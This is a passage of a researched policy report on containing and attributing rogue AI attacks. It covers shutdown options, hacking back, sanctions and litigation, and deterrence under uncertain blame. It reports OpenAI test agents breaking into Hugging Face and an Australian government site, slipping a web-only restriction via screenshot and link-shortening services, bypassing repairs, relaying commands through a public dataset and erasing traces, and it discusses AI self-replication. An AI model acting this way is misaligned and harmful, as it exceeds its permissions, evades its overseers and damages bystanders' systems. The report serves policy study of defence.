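Defenders cannot count on such copies running out of supplies. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that an autonomous weapon in the physical world eventually needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, whereas software can copy itself and keep attacking without them. The software still uses electricity and processing power that someone else pays for, so the owner of the computers has a chance to notice it.

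Defenders may also hesitate to switch off a copy even when it is easy to find, for example if it runs on a server that a hospital needs for surgery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends deciding in advance who can authorise a shutdown and which functions have to continue by other means.

### Copies in several countries

Suppose ten copies of an AI are running in five countries, two in each, and the authorities in four of the countries switch theirs off. If each remaining copy makes one new copy a day, there will be 16 after three days, more than the original ten. The authorities in all five countries would therefore have to act at almost the same time, and to do that they would need to agree on which machines to shut down, but not on who was to blame.

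Governments may struggle to do this during a crisis. In RAND's European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations were too slow. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests protocols that international organisations could activate without waiting for a new agreement between states. It proposes that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies develop one for cross-border AI incidents. Such a protocol could speed up warnings and the exchange of technical traces, but the UN office could not switch off a data centre in a country that refused to cooperate. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would then have to choose between persuading that country and violating its sovereignty.

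*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency response plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The players in RAND's American exercises wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before any crisis. According to Smith and colleagues, players in one of the four runs also warned that a rogue AI might have compromised the communications needed for a joint response.

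### Why the developer's name helps

Even a complete list of running machines would omit copies in storage. A stored model is a set of files that uses no processing power and sends no traffic, so a victim has no trace of it. The developer may have records of where it saved the weights, which later models it trained from them, and which other copies its staff are using. OpenAI had this inside access and still overlooked one version of its prototype at first. An outsider with a list of attacking machines would not have known what else to look for.

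Knowing the developer's name tells defenders whom to ask for records, which are just as useful for this purpose if the developer did nothing wrong.

But these records cover only the copies the developer controls. The laboratory in Paris cannot know where everyone who downloaded its model has put it, and a company whose weights were stolen cannot know where the stolen copies are. Either could give cloud companies the hash of the weights file to search for, but the search would miss altered copies.

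The developer may also withhold information. Shamir and colleagues report that governments in the exercises depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and suggest using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more.

### Shutdowns that need no target

Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice to counter a rogue AI worldwide. He assumed that somebody had already established that the threat was imminent and catastrophic. His three options therefore require confidence about how dangerous the AI is, but not a list of the machines running it. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, also wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down power systems on a large scale, but he doubts that anyone could reach that confidence quickly.

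One option is to send another AI after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two versions. The first, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would not have to recognise the rogue AI, but it would also take computing power from bystanders. The second, a "hunter/killer AI", would search for the rogue AI and delete it. It could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But it would have to be powerful enough to win and still remain under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could do both, because the restrictions that kept it under control might also make it lose. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than his other options, but he calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly to clean up after containment, since they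 cannot immediately cut an AI off from the power and networks it depends on.

Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer considers doing in three ways:

- The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are probably abroad.
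- The organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system could switch them off. This may be more practical, because nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other servers keep copies of the directory, so most names would go on working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.
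- Workers could disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Vermeer thinks complete disconnection is impossible in any useful time, given more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

An internet shutdown might stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, but it would not remove the AI from any machine. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to organise their work offline.

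The last option is to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground, producing a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires and electronic parts. At its strongest, 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the full field strength over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 150 explosions.

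Other nuclear powers could easily mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. The pulses might also wreck the electricity grids that people need while leaving the AI running in well-shielded buildings. Vermeer doubts the option is viable. He thinks cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better if authorities could identify particular targets.

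Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and nobody has tested any of these measures against a rogue AI. He excluded local measures and anything that required long negotiations with other countries, so his pessimism about the three options does not apply to a plan that governments have agreed on and rehearsed in advance.

### What it costs not to know

The less defenders know about where an AI is running, the more uninvolved data centres they are likely to shut down. Suppose a rogue AI is in one of twenty similar data centres. If defenders know which one, they can close only that one. If they can narrow it down to four, they have to close all four, including three that aren't running the AI. If they have no idea, they have to close all twenty. They could spend longer searching, but the AI might move in the meantime.

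Gruetzemacher expects the harm from containment to increase in jumps. He sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data centre, the next extend to cloud regions and networks, and the most severe shut down power and production. He thinks an AI that has escaped one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three, so the authorities might have to go straight from closing one building to much wider restrictions. If they could not identify the AI's systems at all, they would probably have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. No incident has tested this prediction.

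Uncertainty can also prolong a shutdown. Gruetzemacher warns that ending containment before the AI is removed puts defenders back where they started. If they cannot tell whether dormant copies remain, they must either keep services off or risk turning them back on.

Wider measures are not necessarily more effective. An electromagnetic pulse could do enormous damage and still leave a shielded data centre running. A single cloud technician who knows which machine a copy is running on could stop it in minutes. But knowing the location doesn't guarantee a harmless shutdown, as Anthropic's customers found in June.

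Governments could improve these choices by preparing before an emergency. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no common framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They say ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, are essential but may not be enough, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

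They recommend that governments track computing resources and consider making companies report AI risks and incidents. Developers should agree on when to escalate a problem, rehearse their response, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Better tracking and reporting could reduce how many bystanders are affected, because defenders would have fewer places to search. Rehearsals would help ensure that somebody at the right site is able and authorised to act.

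Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, examine how authorities could find the hardware. They see no technical obstacles to tracking AI chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but judge that chips able to report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government power. Preparing for emergencies might require less surveillance.

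A register of AI chips would tell authorities where a large model could be running, but they would still need technical attribution to find the one attacking. It would help less with hijacked personal computers. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring consumer hardware among the least developed of their proposals. Some players in RAND's American exercises wanted manufacturers to build physical shutdown switches into robots and similar machines, which would not rely on software that an AI might have compromised. But Smith and colleagues report that players in two of the four runs raised concerns about security and civil rights if many networked products had such switches.

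## Why does striking back at attacking machines hit bystanders?

A victim who cannot get an attacking machine switched off may be tempted to hack back, which means breaking into the machine or flooding it with traffic. Technical attribution is enough to aim such a strike, but the machine often belongs to someone uninvolved in the attack.

Attackers use other people's machines because doing so hides their location, leaves the owners to pay for the machines, and may make the traffic look ordinary to the victim. They can also connect through several machines, so the victim sees only the last one. If the parcel company in Rotterdam had wiped the server that was copying its records, a dentist in Lyon might have lost her patients' files, while the agent run from Toronto would have lost only one relay.

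To justify wiping the server, the staff would have needed to know whose it was, what else it did, and whether disabling it would end the attack. They would also have needed a reason not to ask the owner or the hosting company to disconnect it.

### Whose machines attacked Hugging Face?

The agents' main base in July 2026 was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet. According to OpenAI, an agent took full control of the customer's container, the isolated compartment that ran the application. The agents used it to forward traffic and query other services with leaked credentials. They also enrolled it in Hugging Face's VPN, a private network for reaching internal systems, so it looked like part of the network they were attacking.

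The storage account the agents had been using belonged to a user of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On July 10 an agent found 14 more leaked credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the agents' message board. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services.

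The agents also used some services without breaking into them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation from September 2026, describes how agents that could at first only load web pages got around that limit. They stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening site, and got a website-screenshot service to open pages containing code. The service's browser ran the code and made requests for the agents. A company that received such a request would have traced it to the screenshot service.

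Even Hugging Face's own site served as a relay. A program the agents had planted on its servers checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands. Tracing the commands to the machine that delivered them would have led back to Hugging Face.

The table lists what a defender could have struck. The last two columns are inferences from how the agents used each system.

| Target | Whose it was | Likely damage | Effect on the agents |
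|---|---|---|---|
| Application on Modal | A Modal customer | The application, and the agents' logs | Loss of their main base until they found another |
| Storage account | A user of Organization 1 | The user's files, and any work that relied on them | Loss of stored code and credentials |
| Accounts with leaked credentials | Hugging Face users | The users' own models and data | Loss of those accounts |
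| Screenshot and link-shortening services | The companies that ran them | Service for their ordinary users | Loss of one way to send requests |
| Dataset carrying commands | On Hugging Face's own site | Hugging Face's service, if the strike hit more than the dataset | A pause until they set up another channel |
| Artifactory server | OpenAI | OpenAI's other research | Loss of their main route to the internet |

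None of these strikes would have reached the models, which were running on OpenAI's computers. Wiping the application on Modal would probably have slowed the agents down, but they had other relays and could look for more.

If Hugging Face had followed the trail further and disabled OpenAI's Artifactory server, the agents would have lost their main route to the internet and stopped attacking for a while. But agents had already bypassed OpenAI's own repairs to that server within days. Hugging Face would also have attacked a company whose part in the intrusion it did not yet understand. The lasting remedy was to stop the test and lock away the model's weights, which only OpenAI could do.

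A strike might also have destroyed evidence, including the logs that Hugging Face recovered from the application on Modal. Swarm traces reports that investigators later decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from the shortened links, which were still public two months after the intrusion. It also reports that the agents had tried to remove traces of their work, so a defender who wiped the machines would have helped them.

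### Modal itself was not compromised

Press reports at first blurred the difference between Modal and its customer. Hugging Face's July 27 account of the incident mentioned an environment on an outside provider's infrastructure. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quoted Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, as saying that the platform "was not compromised in any way". On July 29, Forlini still wrote that an agent had accessed Modal's systems, but the same article reported that Hugging Face had edited its account that day to say that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised.

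The correction matters because it changes which response is appropriate. If the agents had broken into Modal's platform, they might have been able to reach any customer's work, and other companies would have had a reason to refuse traffic from all of Modal. But the agents controlled one customer's container, so stopping it was enough to take away their base. Modal's *a note on the hugging face agent incident* adds that the attack affected no other customer's work. Modal has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although OpenAI reached the same one in its investigation.

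The customer let anyone on the internet run code on the machine, but that doesn't show that the customer took part in the attack, or that wiping the machine would do less harm than asking Modal to stop it. Modal does not allow such open access by default, and it recommends requiring a login and limiting which addresses an application can contact, so the customer was arguably careless and not an innocent bystander. Carelessness may be a good reason for a cloud company to suspend an application, or for a victim to claim compensation from its owner.

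### Microsoft cut off No-IP's customers

Lawful disruption can hit bystanders too. No-IP, a service run by the company Vitalwerks, gives fixed names to computers and other devices whose internet addresses keep changing. Each customer gets one or more hostnames under a domain that No-IP owns, so a criminal's control server and a family's security camera may share a domain.

On June 30, 2014, Microsoft obtained an American court order giving it control of 23 of these domains. Criminals were using No-IP hostnames to control two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) explains that Microsoft meant to receive all the traffic for these domains, filter out the malicious part and let the rest through. But lawful users lost their connections as well.

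The number of bystanders affected by Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains is disputed. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) states that nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. In another statement, No-IP gives 1.8 million as the number of customers who ran those hostnames. iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure* gave an early figure of four million hosts down. These figures cannot all be counts of people, because they variously refer to hostnames, devices and customers. No-IP was also in a legal dispute in which a high number helped its case.

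According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Takes Action Against Alleged Malware Creators, Distributors Through Seizure of No-IP.Com*, No-IP argued that Microsoft's servers could not handle billions of queries from No-IP's customers, while Microsoft claimed to have built a robust system for high volumes of traffic. Many lawful users lost service. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, according to the digital rights group EFF, but the last users were offline for nearly a week.

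The seizure did some good. It targeted malware that, by Microsoft's count, had affected more than 7.4 million Windows users. Because it was so broad, it cut off attackers nobody had identified as well as lawful customers. The security site Securelist found that it had disrupted many spying operations that used No-IP hostnames for their control servers, none of which Microsoft had set out to stop.

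Microsoft had sued Vitalwerks and two men it accused of creating and spreading the malware. Naming the men did not protect No-IP's customers, because the seizure applied to whole domains. Microsoft was also wrong to accuse Vitalwerks, and accepted in the settlement that the company had not knowingly been involved and that the criminals had abused its service.

No-IP complained that it would have acted at once if Microsoft had contacted it. Microsoft replied that it had found malware that No-IP's own checks had missed. Both claims may be true, since a company can overlook a malicious hostname and still remove it once told about it. Warning No-IP might have alerted the criminals if the warning leaked, but it would probably have spared most lawful users.

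### Police repaired machines infected with Emotet

Removing Emotet in 2021 interfered with far more bystander machines than a typical counterattack would, but harmed them much less. Emotet was malware that spread by email, and its operators used it to install other criminals' malware. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, nearly all of which belonged to victims.

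In January 2021, police in eight countries took over Emotet's control servers. German police then used the servers to send infected machines a replacement file. The file cut each machine's link to the criminals, and on April 25 it uninstalled Emotet.

The police sent the file through Emotet's own update channel, so it went only to machines running Emotet. Microsoft's method, by contrast, had selected every hostname under a domain, including millions that had nothing to do with malware. The police's file disabled only Emotet and left the owner's files alone, so a mistake would have done less harm than wiping a server. The wait of about three months gave owners and investigators time to look for other infections before the traces of Emotet disappeared.

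Police had legal authority and access to the seized servers, whereas a private victim would usually have to guess what was on the machines it was changing. Even so, nobody asked each owner for permission, and the file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. Emotet returned in November 2021, when its operators began building a new network of infected machines.

A similar operation could clean up machines that AI agents had taken over, if defenders could recognise the agents' software and remove it safely. But the agents might then take over other machines. Police avoided much of that problem with Emotet by seizing the servers that controlled it, whereas the model behind an agent may be running on a computer that police cannot find or reach.

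### The case for letting victims hack back

American law generally forbids anyone to enter a computer without permission, even if that computer is attacking them. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have made an exception. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the bill in 2017 and 2019, but Congress never passed it.

The bill would have let a victim of a persistent intrusion enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the intrusion or watch the attacker's behaviour. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first, and would have had a defence against criminal charges but not against a lawsuit from the computer's owner. Destroying other people's data would have remained a crime. The bill would also have protected the use of beacons, code placed in a file that reports the file's location if somebody steals it.

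When the police can't stop an attack, the victim still has no better information about whose machine they would be striking. Supporters of hacking back rightly point to weaknesses in policing. They argue that the victim is often the only one who can act in time, because the police may need court orders or another country's help to reach a machine that is copying a company's data now. They add that some governments protect criminals or lack the staff to pursue them, so a victim may never get help.

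The bill distinguished the attacker's computer from an "intermediary" computer, which an attacker uses but does not own, and gave no protection for intentionally gaining remote access to an intermediary's machine. If the bill had been law in July 2026, Hugging Face could not have relied on it to break into the Modal customer's container if it knew the container belonged to a bystander. But the word "intentionally" might have protected a company that honestly mistook the container for the attacker's own, so a defender who had investigated less could have had a better excuse.

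Misidentification also becomes more likely with every machine in the chain. Suppose investigators have to identify three links correctly to trace an attack from the machine they see to the attacker's own, and they are 90% sure of each. If errors are independent, they can be only about 73% sure of the whole chain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and more than a quarter of such strikes would hit the wrong machine. A law requiring higher confidence would reduce the errors, but the extra investigation would take time, and the case for hacking back depends largely on speed.

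Opponents also fear escalation, because the owner of an attacked machine may not know or care that the attacker thinks it is defending itself. In the Berggruen Institute's *Why It's So Hard to Stop a Cyberattack*, two RAND researchers warn that governments can start a conflict by mistake if they strike the wrong country, and that cyber weapons can spread beyond their target. They are writing about states, but a company would face the same problem with less intelligence to go on and no authority to settle the resulting dispute. Supporters might reply that entering one computer to read its logs is much less provocative than disabling a power grid, but the owner may not be able to tell at first whether the intruder came to read the logs or to do damage.

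Hugging Face's recovery of the agents' logs gives supporters of striking back a good example, because the company could hardly have got that evidence from its own servers. Its published summary, which Schneier quotes, omits how it got the logs and whether the machine's owner agreed. Copying logs requires less certainty about the culprit than deleting files does. It can still expose a bystander's private data, and changing files or timestamps during the copying can make the evidence less useful to the police. When the host is a known company such as Modal, asking it to preserve and hand over the logs avoids much of this risk.

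A beacon would have been less intrusive, but it too might have misled Hugging Face in July. On July 12 an agent used the container on Modal to download a private file from a user's Hugging Face account. If a beacon in that file had activated in the container, it would have reported a bystander's address.

### Do faster attacks make hacking back more useful?

The agents at Hugging Face spread within hours, which strengthens the argument that victims cannot wait for the police. But instead of hacking back, a victim can cut off its own machines and credentials in the same time, with much less risk to strangers.

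An AI agent's speed also makes each strike less effective. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents greatly increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". Suppose defenders need an hour to trace and disable a relay, and an agent needs five minutes to find another. Even if the agent uses only one relay at a time, the strikes will keep it offline for only 5 minutes in every 65, or about 8% of the time. Each round may also damage another bystander's machine. Strikes would work better against an agent that depended on one irreplaceable machine, but defenders would first have to find out that it did.

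Agents also leave far more evidence to interpret. According to Forlini, most of the actions Hugging Face had to sort through had led nowhere. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A defender in a hurry might have missed this and struck back with real destructive commands.

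Some defenders may want to automate their counterattacks to keep up. Suppose the parcel company in Rotterdam and the dental practice in Lyon both have software that strikes any machine attacking them. The agent attacks Rotterdam through the server in Lyon. Rotterdam's software strikes that server, and the practice's software detects an attack from Rotterdam and strikes back. Within seconds, two victims are damaging each other's systems while the agent moves to another relay. Requiring a person to approve each strike would probably prevent this, but it would give up much of the speed the software was meant to provide.

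## Which responses fail without a named responsible party?

Sanctions, criminal trials, lawsuits and retaliation against a state require a named responsible party, because banks, courts and governments have to know whose account to freeze, whom to summon or which state to retaliate against. Seizure is a partial exception, because a court can order it while the property's owner is still unknown. Defenders can block an address, cancel a password or strike a server as soon as they find it, even if they don't know who is responsible.

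### Sanctions need a name that banks can check

Financial sanctions freeze a party's property and forbid others to do business with it. Banks and companies do most of the enforcement by checking their customers against a published list. *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* gives legal certainty as the reason for publishing the names.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) requires each listing for a cyberattack to state its grounds and, where available, the information needed to identify the listed party. For a person, this can include aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, passport number and address. For an organisation, it can include the registration number and place of business.

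Freezing the assets of "APT10", a hacking group, would achieve little because no bank has an account under that name. The EU sanctions entry for Gao Qiang, whom the EU listed in July 2020, identifies a person by his name, birth date and a flat number in Tianjin. In its reasons for listing him, the EU attributes Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign that stole commercial data from multinational companies, to APT10. It connects Gao to the group through the group's command-and-control servers and a company that had employed him. The entry also gives five other names for the group, but the label "APT10" appears only in the reasons.

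The person named need not have carried out the attack. The EU can also list anyone who supported or facilitated it, "whether by action or omission", and anyone associated with those people.

All member states have to agree to a listing. The Council then sends the party its reasons, or publishes a notice if it has no address for the party, and the party can submit observations. The Council has to review its decision if the party submits observations or if substantial new evidence appears. The party can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing. In the meantime, it can apply for access to frozen money for needs such as food, rent, medicine and legal fees, but it cannot enforce claims over contracts that the sanctions disrupted.

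In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a similar list. A 2015 presidential order allows the Treasury to designate people and organisations responsible for serious cyberattacks from abroad, or complicit in them. An entry gives the party's name, the sanctions programme it falls under and any identifying details OFAC has. Since 2018, these details have sometimes included cryptocurrency addresses. The reasons usually appear in a separate press release. A listed party can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the designation was mistaken or that circumstances have changed. It can also sue in federal court, which mainly examines whether OFAC's decision was reasonable on the evidence OFAC had.

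Sanctions might fail against an AI that ran without an owner, as they did against software that nobody owned. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from. The sanctions covered programs that ran on a public blockchain and that nobody could alter or switch off. Users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law did not cover these programs because they were not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

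Sanctions on an AI company are easier to imagine, at least in Europe. The EU's definition of a cyberattack covers access that a system's owner has not authorised and does not mention intention. An attack by a rogue agent from outside the EU could meet that definition if the effects were significant enough. But adding a large developer to the sanctions list would also stop its European customers from paying it, and every member state would have to accept that. American cyber sanctions are meant for foreign threats and would be a poor fit for an American developer such as OpenAI.

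### Prosecutors also need to prove a state of mind

Police can open an investigation without a suspect, as Hugging Face asked them to do in July 2026. An American judge can issue an arrest warrant for someone whose name is unknown if the warrant describes the person precisely enough. But a trial needs an actual person or company as the defendant.

For many hacking offences, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. If a person broke into the computer, identifying that person does much to prove this. If an AI agent broke in against its operator's wishes, prosecutors can know who the operator is and still have no case against them.

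In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered Australian government websites and copied unpublished statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI itself told the government that the agent was responsible. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

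The Australian government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, it would apply to a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful activity, if the company did not take reasonable measures to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that anyone intended the harm, but they would still have to establish whose model caused it. They would also have to show what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken, which could be hard to settle in such a new field.

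### A lawsuit can start without a name

In American courts, a victim can often sue unnamed "John Doe" defendants, then get court orders that make internet companies identify them. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people whom it accused of using stolen customer keys to misuse its AI service. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and within about two months Microsoft had named four of the defendants. A lawsuit can therefore help identify a culprit and disrupt an attack, but the victim can't collect damages until a defendant is identified.

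Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had an obvious defendant but indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued instead on September 29. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and it wants a court to bar those agents from entering other parties' systems without permission.

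LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes the most obvious defence in a rogue AI case, but it may not be enough for LASST to win. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law, which covers people who gain access "knowingly", and stopping OpenAI from blaming its agents does not in itself prove that the company knew what they were doing.

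LASST had little trouble identifying the defendant, but it also has to show that it is entitled to sue, since it does not claim that anyone hacked it. LASST argues that it was harmed because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

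### Courts can seize property whose owner is unknown

Criminal forfeiture requires a defendant because it takes property from someone a court has convicted. In American civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, so a case may be titled "United States v." followed by a quantity of bitcoin. The government has to identify the property, connect it to a crime, and publish a notice. Anyone who claims the property can then contest the case, including an owner who knew nothing about the crime. If nobody comes forward, the court can award the property to the government.

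This allows a government to take a cryptocurrency wallet when it has nobody to charge. In May 2021, criminals using DarkSide ransomware disrupted Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, which paid them about 75 bitcoin. The FBI traced the payment through bitcoin's public transaction record and seized 63.7 bitcoin in June, when it had not announced charges against any of the attackers. It had the wallet's private key, the secret number needed to spend the money. Internet domains can be easier to take, since a judge can order the company that manages all ".com" names to hand one over. If a company in another country manages the domain, the government usually needs that country's help.

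Forfeiture might work against an AI's own resources. Suppose an agent steals money and moves it to a wallet that no person controls. Nobody can sue or imprison the agent, but a court could still declare the money forfeit. Investigators would then need the private key, or an exchange or currency issuer that could freeze the funds, because a court order does not move cryptocurrency by itself.

Investigators can correctly identify a crime but mistake who owns the property they seize. OpenAI's agents worked through accounts that belonged to bystanders. If the authorities had seized the contents of those accounts as tools of the crime, the owners would have had to notice the case and come forward to get their property back. Contesting a forfeiture also costs money, and the owner of a small account may decide not to try.

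### Retaliation by states

In international law, countermeasures are responses short of armed force that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the usual rules, set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, a state may aim countermeasures only at the state responsible for the violation, so a government that picks the wrong state breaks the law itself.

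A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does. Australia could not have taken countermeasures against the United States just because OpenAI has its headquarters there. It would have had to show that the American government had directed the agent or failed in a duty of its own.

Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or ending aid, do not require a finding of responsibility, although they are unlikely to help if aimed at the wrong government. The plea of necessity does not require one either. It excuses an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm an essential interest of other states. A government might rely on necessity to disable a foreign server running a dangerous AI, without claiming that the server's home country had done anything wrong.

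### How wrong blame weakens deterrence

Governments retaliate partly to discourage later attacks. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model deterrence when the victim cannot be sure who attacked. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may lead it to miss a real attack, see an attack where there was none, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, the US Defense Department first blamed Iraq for break-ins to its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

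Punishing a guilty suspect is worth y to the defender, where y is between 0 and 1. Punishing an innocent one is worth y − 1, which is a loss. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability β, punishment is worth βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) on average, or y − (1 − β). The defender therefore punishes only when β is greater than 1 − y. If y = ¼, the defender must be more than 75% sure.

An attacker gains x from an attack and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. It attacks when x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of punishment. The risk of being punished because of a false alarm does not discourage it from attacking, since it faces that risk even if it does not attack.

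When one country becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack of unclear origin and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk, so they attack more too. Deterring each enemy separately doesn't account for this effect.

An example from the paper shows how confusion between two attackers can undo deterrence. Countries A and B each get a chance to attack with probability one third, and otherwise neither does. An attack is worth 1 to A with probability 80%, and ½ otherwise. To B, it is worth 1 or ¼ with equal probability. The defender must be more than 75% sure who attacked before it punishes anyone. At first it misses a third of A's attacks. After it improves its detection, it misses none of them, but the ones it would have missed before now look like B's.

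| Attack | Defender misses it | Evidence points to A | Evidence points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By A, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By A, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By B, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, evidence that points to B is always right. Evidence that points to A is right in 16 cases out of 21, or 76%, which is just enough for the defender to act on, so it punishes on both kinds of evidence. A therefore faces a two-thirds risk of punishment when it attacks, and B faces a one-third risk, so each attacks only when an attack is worth 1.

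After the improvement, most of the evidence that points to B comes from attacks by A. At the old rates of attack, that evidence is right only 38% of the time, so the defender stops acting on it. B can then attack without risk and does so at every chance. Some of B's extra attacks look like A's, and evidence that points to A is now right only 62% of the time. The defender stops punishing A too, and A also attacks at every chance. The overall probability of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, although the defender detects more attacks. If the defender had kept acting on the weak evidence against B, it would at first have punished an innocent country more often than a guilty one, and A would have escaped each time B was wrongly punished.

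In the model, better detection helps if it doesn't change the defender's ability to tell attackers apart, and reducing false alarms also helps. But a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without knowing who was responsible.

Seeking more certainty about the culprit can also make attacks more likely. Suppose investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack that contains the code is now certain to be North Korean, but an attack without it seems less likely to be North Korean than before, so the defender hesitates to respond. In the paper's example, this raises the probability of an attack from 25% to 33%. Something similar might happen if AI vendors began marking their agents' traffic, because investigators could be too quick to clear a vendor when the mark was missing.

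Attackers can also deliberately create confusion about who is responsible. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean IP addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, the best country to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to recognise, because the defender will readily believe it is guilty.

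The economists Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky find that a defender can reduce attacks by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy is harsher after some kinds of evidence, but it may be milder when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that retaliating after every attack risks punishing the wrong party and could start a catastrophic conflict.

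The model is theoretical, and the historical cases illustrate it but don't test it. It assumes that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is and weigh the risk of punishment sensibly, which may be truer of an intelligence service than of a small group of teenagers.

### What a name achieves when the attacker is an AI

Legal penalties are poorly suited to a rogue AI. A court cannot summon an AI, which has no money or liberty to take. Penalties instead reach the developer or the operator, who did not decide to attack anyone, but they can affect how careful those parties are beforehand.

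Baliga and colleagues mention pollution as a similar problem, since inspectors can often measure it but can't tell which factory it came from. Suppose a developer could prevent its agents from going rogue by spending $10 million on safeguards. Without them, there is a 50% chance of an attack, which carries a $40 million penalty. If investigators always identify the developer, skipping the safeguards costs it $20 million on average, so it should pay for them. If investigators succeed only one time in five, skipping them costs $4 million on average, and a developer that cares only about money will take the risk. Blaming the wrong developer makes this worse, because a company that may have to pay for its competitors' attacks benefits less from preventing its own.

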